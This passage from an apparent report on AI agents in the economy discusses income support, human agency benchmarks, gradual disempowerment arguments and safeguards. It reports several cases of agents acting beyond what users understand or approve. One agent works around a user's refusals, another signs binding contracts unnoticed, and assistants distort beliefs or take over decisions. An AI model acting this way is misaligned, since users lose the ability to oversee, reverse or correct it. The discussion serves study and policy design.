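Retraining is the most popular remedy, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that it has significant limits. The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential, so some people would need one even for work they could already do.

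Trials of job training have had mixed results. In a large American trial that began in 2011, the research firm Mathematica found that people eligible for government-funded training did not clearly earn more after 30 months than people who received only help with finding a job. Programmes that prepare people for specific jobs with local employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several in 2022 and found that they raised earnings by more than a tenth. These programmes selected applicants for motivation and basic skills, so they might not work as well for everyone.

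Agents make retraining harder, because a new model may learn the same occupation before a trainee finishes a year-long course. RAISE US plans to test new incentives for employers to retrain staff, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026), but it launched only in June.

### Wage insurance and portable benefits

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference in wages when they move to a lower-paid job. An American programme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Somebody whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. A Canadian trial of a similar payment in the 1990s found only a small effect on employment.

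Wage insurance suits a single, clear loss of pay. It would be harder to apply to the translator, who has no employer to confirm a dismissal and whose rates may keep falling after the two years end.

Portable benefits are sick pay, pensions and insurance that workers keep when they change jobs. In an agent market, each buyer could add 10% to every payment, so the $60 check would put $6 into the translator's account. Software could easily administer this, even across hundreds of small jobs. But contributions shrink with earnings, and the original $600 job would have added $60. Portable benefits therefore protect people who change buyers better than they protect people who lose work.

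### Negative income tax and shared ownership

A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone with no earnings would get the full $15,000, and each dollar earned would reduce the payment by 50 cents. If the translator's annual earnings fell from $60,000 to $12,000, the payment would be $9,000. The scheme would work for the self-employed, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused their loss of income.

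The main objection to a negative income tax is that people may work less. OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation, gave 1,000 low-income Americans an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. A negative income tax could reduce work by more, because its payments fall as earnings rise and OpenResearch's did not. But if agents made human work scarce, a small reduction in hours would matter less.

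Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, would prefer to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown quote his argument that plentiful jobs let workers demand better pay and conditions, while cash payments alone might not.

Tomašev and colleagues also mention paying a basic income in a community's own agent currency. Recipients would have to prove that they were real, unique people, perhaps with an iris scan, so that nobody could collect extra payments through false identities. They could spend the currency on computing, but they couldn't use it for rent unless they could exchange it for ordinary money.

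Any large payment needs a source of funds that doesn't shrink with wages. In the town where agents took two tasks and saved little, average pay fell by $12,000 and the owners received $7.2 million. Taxing the owners' income at one sixth would raise $1.2 million, enough to restore every worker's income to $60,000. If the workers had jointly owned one sixth of the capital, they would have received the same amount as a dividend.

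Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Alaska already does something similar with oil money. Its investment fund pays residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work.

Shared ownership has the advantage that dividends rise as income moves from workers to owners. But a government would first have to buy the shares or require companies to hand them over, which is harder if the companies are abroad. Dividends can also fall in a market crash, just when more people need them, and whoever controls the fund would have power over people who may have lost political influence along with their jobs.

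## Whether people keep control of economic decisions

Suppose a school librarian lets an agent run her household budget. She asks it to keep her savings out of tobacco shares and find cheap electricity from renewable sources. The agent signs an 18-month contract at a good rate, but she doesn't learn that she is locked in until she wants to move house. Meanwhile, her electricity company has begun to plan mainly for data centres, which buy far more electricity than households do.

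The librarian chose her own aims, but she did not understand what the agent had signed and could not undo it. She also has less say than before in what her electricity company does. Human agency in an economy of AI agents has three parts, and a person can lose one while keeping the others:

- Choosing aims: people decide for themselves what their money and work are for.
- Overseeing their own affairs: people understand what an agent does in their name and can reverse it.
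- Influencing the economy: people can together affect what the economy produces and whom it serves.

### Gains that people report

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 people who used chatbots daily, 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. In spring and summer 2025, participants recorded videos of their AI use, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve gave another interview later. Google funded the study.

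Participants most often felt better able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore credited her higher pay to AI help with emails and meetings. A father used a chatbot to judge whether the clinicians supporting his autistic son knew their field. Serious mistakes rarely discouraged people from using AI. One business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors and still hadn't delivered it ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it.

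People with unstable lives gave AI a wider role and reported the largest gains. People who doubted their own judgement tended to defer to AI. One woman kept revising her emails because she assumed the chatbot's version was better than hers.

Few participants felt they had gained influence over the labour market, government or technology, and one described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The study suggests that people can feel more in control of their own lives without feeling more influential. It cannot show whether they actually became more capable, because it relied on keen users' own reports and had no comparison group. The chatbots also mostly gave advice and did not buy things.

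Agents that act for people could add to these gains. They save hours of comparing prices and filling in forms, and they can deal with a seller in any language and haggle for people who hate it. In Huang and Xiao's simulated car rentals, assistants cancelled unwanted extras that most renters forgot about.

### What assistants do with other people's decisions

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how assistants behave, not how their users feel. It defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting on the world. A language model wrote 3,000 requests, 500 for each of six behaviours, and the researchers sent them to 25 models. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

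| Behaviour | Situation in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | The user holds an unusual value that costs money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | A long paragraph contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | The user asks the model to make a major life choice | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | The user wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
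| Maintaining social boundaries | The user proposes a close relationship | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | The request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |

The tests of value manipulation involve people with odd priorities, such as somebody who would give up money for palindromes. A model loses points if it steers the person back towards the money. A shopping agent would face a similar test if the person it shopped for boycotted the cheapest shop. Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but scored 25% on the value manipulation tests, the lowest of any developer.

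On important decisions, developers' average scores ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic to 17.8% for xAI. Models typically hesitated and then recommended a course of action anyway. But scores can change quickly. Twelve older models almost never asked a clarifying question, while the newest models tested, all from 2025, scored between 62% and 81%.

Marking such answers is also partly a matter of opinion. When 468 people marked 900 of them, o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An individual person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. Each test is also just a single message. A higher score isn't always better for the user, since an agent that asked about every detail of every purchase would save them little time.

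Real conversations give some idea of how often people hand over too much to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values.

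Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

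Users gave these worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained an agent mainly on customers' ratings might reward it for taking decisions away from them. But the ratings may also be high because some people like to defer, and the study did not track how users' decisions turned out.

### How control slips away

Defaults can replace a person's aims without persuasion. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up themselves. Most of those enrolled automatically kept the company's default contribution and fund. The default helped many of them to save, but the company had in effect decided how much. An agent makes hundreds of such choices for a person, and PriceBench found that two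 models from the same developer can put very different values on a better hotel.

Approval can also become a habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents that work with files. Problems with users' approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. These figures don't measure how often approval fails, since they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

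Refusing an agent's requests may not be enough to control what it does. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee turned down several requests, then watched the agent try another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had set.

Still, people who frequently approve agents' actions may be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. That works for hour-long tasks, but an agent may complete a purchase before anyone can interrupt it.

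*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that a person can keep the final say over something an AI has produced without controlling the action it carries out. The librarian, for example, might have approved her electricity contract with a fingerprint and still not known about the lock-in.

#### Lost skills and changed habits

Skills can fade when people stop using them. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. There seems to be no comparable evidence on bargaining or budgeting.

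Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. As an example of a harmless loss, they cite people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. By that standard, people who forget how to haggle lose little as long as their agent bargains well, but they can't oversee the agent if they can no longer tell whether it does.

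*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that people should regularly do the work without AI, rotate between tasks and face some deliberate friction before they approve an agent's output. An employer could require all this, but few households will practise comparing insurance policies to keep up the skill.

People may also adapt to what the system handles well. Writers and musicians already adjust their work to suit recommendation algorithms. A caterer might drop an unusual menu because agents keep misclassifying it, and customers might stop asking for it because their agents never find it. They would still be choosing freely, but the software would have narrowed their options.

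### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. Their paper, released in January 2025, covers culture and government as well as the economy. The economic argument has six steps:

1. The economy serves people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that it will. A customer can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because her work is useful to somebody.
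2. People steer the economy in two ways. They act deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because firms and governments depend on workers, customers and taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.
3. AI can take over both roles. If firms use AI in place of workers, less money reaches households. AI systems also increasingly decide what firms and households buy.
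4. Firms then have less reason to respond to people. A strike achieves little if agents can do the work the same afternoon, and a boycott achieves little if households account for only a small part of sales.
5. Some markets already reward things that harm people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
6. Losses of influence reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for more of it, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to please voters.

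People could lose control of economic decisions without anyone planning it. A firm that requires human approval may lose business to one that does not. Young people may also avoid training for work they expect AI to take over, which gives employers more reason to automate.

The first two steps describe the current economy, but the replacement of people in both roles is a forecast. Agents placed well under 1% of online retail orders in late 2026, and AI's effects on employment were still modest. If an agent buys a kettle because the person it acts for wants one, that person's wishes still drive the sale. Consumers lose influence only if their incomes shrink, if agents depart from their wishes, or if AI companies' own purchases of chips and electricity outgrow all other spending.

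#### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps through investments or public payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people's spending starts at 99% of the total and grows 2% a year, while spending that serves only AI operations starts at 1% and grows 20% a year. After 30 years, people spend 1.8 times as much as at the start, but their share of the total has fallen to 43%. Conventional measures of living standards would show only the improvement.

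In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy. If a household's income rose from $30,000 to $45,000 while its rent and electricity bills rose from $12,000 to $40,000, the money left for everything else would fall from $18,000 to $5,000. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the extreme this could threaten human survival.

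### Objections and replies

#### People would still own the capital

If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, adds that these owners could have AI invest for them, so they would not need to understand markets to stay rich. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily made copies might keep wages low, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

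In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge replies that humanity could live off its capital, but that this would not happen by default in a competitive AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite his example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. The example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations and the people who displaced them were human.

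People can also own a company without deciding what it does. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do from day to day, and the law would formalize that separation in an A-corp, which people would own and AI would run. But owners can benefit without making every decision, and they can step in through courts and shareholder votes when something goes badly wrong.

Ownership would protect some people far better than others. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. The critique acknowledges this and predicts that a few people will come to hold most economic power. It gives a guess that either this outcome or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals is ten times as likely as a future in which AI does what people want and all of humanity loses power anyway. Someone who owns nothing may fare about the same whether a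 few people hold power or no people do.

#### People would still have votes and laws

Votes and property rights can protect people who do no paid work. Politicians court retired people, for example. But every democracy so far has still needed many other people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, so the example may not hold for a democracy that needs very few.

The closest comparison is with "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their people. The paper also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the last two. The Gulf monarchies spend much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies, and their citizens are prosperous but have little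 political power.

Economists and political scientists disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect in general. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a new source of revenue, but AI might also replace a country's civil servants and police officers, which oil never did.

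Kulveit and colleagues also warn that public payments would give the state economic leverage over the households that live on them.

#### Agents could carry human wishes into markets

If every person had a capable and loyal agent, markets might reflect human wishes better than they do now. According to the critique, it could even be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is better informed and less selfish than people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving competition.

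They reply that loyal agents can still produce results nobody wants. The agents whose sales caused the nurse to lose her shares, for example, had all followed their instructions. Loyal agents could help their principals negotiate rules against such outcomes, but they could also help each firm find ways around those rules. Whether cleverer negotiators make cooperation easier is an open question.

The critique also describes the scenario in which the disempowerment argument would be most convincing. In it, about twenty companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it. The AI does not seek power but also does not fully serve its users, and firms gain by using it anyway. People come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term risks, and those who object fall behind those who don't. This scenario requires AI to stay moderately imperfect in the same way for years, even though companies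 could use AI to improve it throughout that time.

#### People would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, so a long decline without serious opposition seems unlikely. Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before it arrives.

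Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely but does not guarantee a good result, since AI companies could lobby against it and governments could use AI to suppress protest. The critique argues that a gradual danger leaves people time to learn and respond, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would also lose the means to respond.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats delegation to AI as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. These ways include the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

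### Safeguards for human choice

A monthly spending limit is the simplest safeguard, but it doesn't restrict long-term commitments. If the librarian caps her agent at $500 a month, it can lose at most $6,000 of her money in a year. An 18-month electricity contract at $90 a month is well within the cap but commits her to $1,620. The limit should therefore count commitments as well as payments, and the agent must not be able to raise it.

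Reversible transactions protect people who notice a mistake afterwards. Shoppers in the European Union can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days. The right does not cover hotel bookings for particular dates or things whose price depends on financial markets, where an agent's mistake could be expensive. Letting people cancel share trades would shift the loss to the other party. A short delay before a trade becomes final would be fairer, but the price could move in the meantime.

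*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and ask for extra confirmation if it can't. This would also make people less likely to approve actions out of habit. If a household's agent makes 60 decisions a week and only two are large or hard to reverse, two careful approvals probably protect its owner better than 60 hurried ones.

#### Decisions reserved for people

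Some decisions deserve a person's attention even if the agent would make them well, because people work out what they want by making such decisions. How the agent asks for that attention affects how much the person can decide. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's agent service can ask a person either to confirm an action or to take back control and change the details. Taking back control would have let the librarian ask for a shorter contract, rather than only say yes or no.

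*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they chose to delegate a task than when the system initiated the delegation. OpenAI's Dots can suggest errands unprompted, so researchers could use them to test whether people mind this less when the suggestion saves them $300.

People can still have little control over a decision reserved for them if they know only what the agent's summary includes. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this reliance on the agent by using summaries that look harmless, or by sending so many requests that the reviewer stops reading them.

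#### The right to deal with a human

European data protection law lets people ask for human review of some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. Since June 2026, European rules have also let customers buying financial services online ask to deal with a person when the company uses a chatbot or similar tool. Neither law gives people a general right to bargain with a human over a flat or a delivery slot.

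Such a right would help people who have no agent or do not want one. It would also require companies to keep staff who understand the work, so people could take over if the agents failed. But a company could comply with a telephone line that keeps callers waiting for an hour, or with an employee who may only repeat the computer's decision. The right would be much more useful if that employee had the authority to change the result.

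#### Whether competition wears safeguards down

Customers' preferences may keep some safeguards in place. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 Americans, many respondents were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight or the final decision. Participants in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, tended to prefer an AI adviser to one that bargained for them. They wanted to stay in control, even though full delegation might have earned them more.

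But the survey also found that people were keener on automation when they expected it to save money. If an agent that never asks for approval gets better prices, some customers will presumably switch to it, which will put pressure on providers that still ask. Firms face stronger pressure to automate, because a purchasing department gets no personal satisfaction from making its own decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how dependence can then reinforce itself. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up, and their staff lose the skills to take over again. Switching the AI off could eventually be as disruptive as switching off a power grid.

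Safeguards that apply to every competitor last longer. Since the 1970s, American law has capped customers' liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, and no bank can win business by removing that protection. Legal minimums for agents could work similarly within one country. They are weaker across borders, because a country that gives up some growth to keep people in charge may fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. They add that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder firms will try to get around it, so safeguards that sacrifice little, such as extra confirmation for irreversible purchases, have better prospects than human approval of everything.

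Governments could also monitor directly whether people are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. Payment companies could already supply some of the spending data, since services such as ChatGPT Wallet record what each buyer approved. If unapproved spending grew quickly, a government could tighten the rules while firms still employed people who knew how to do the buying.
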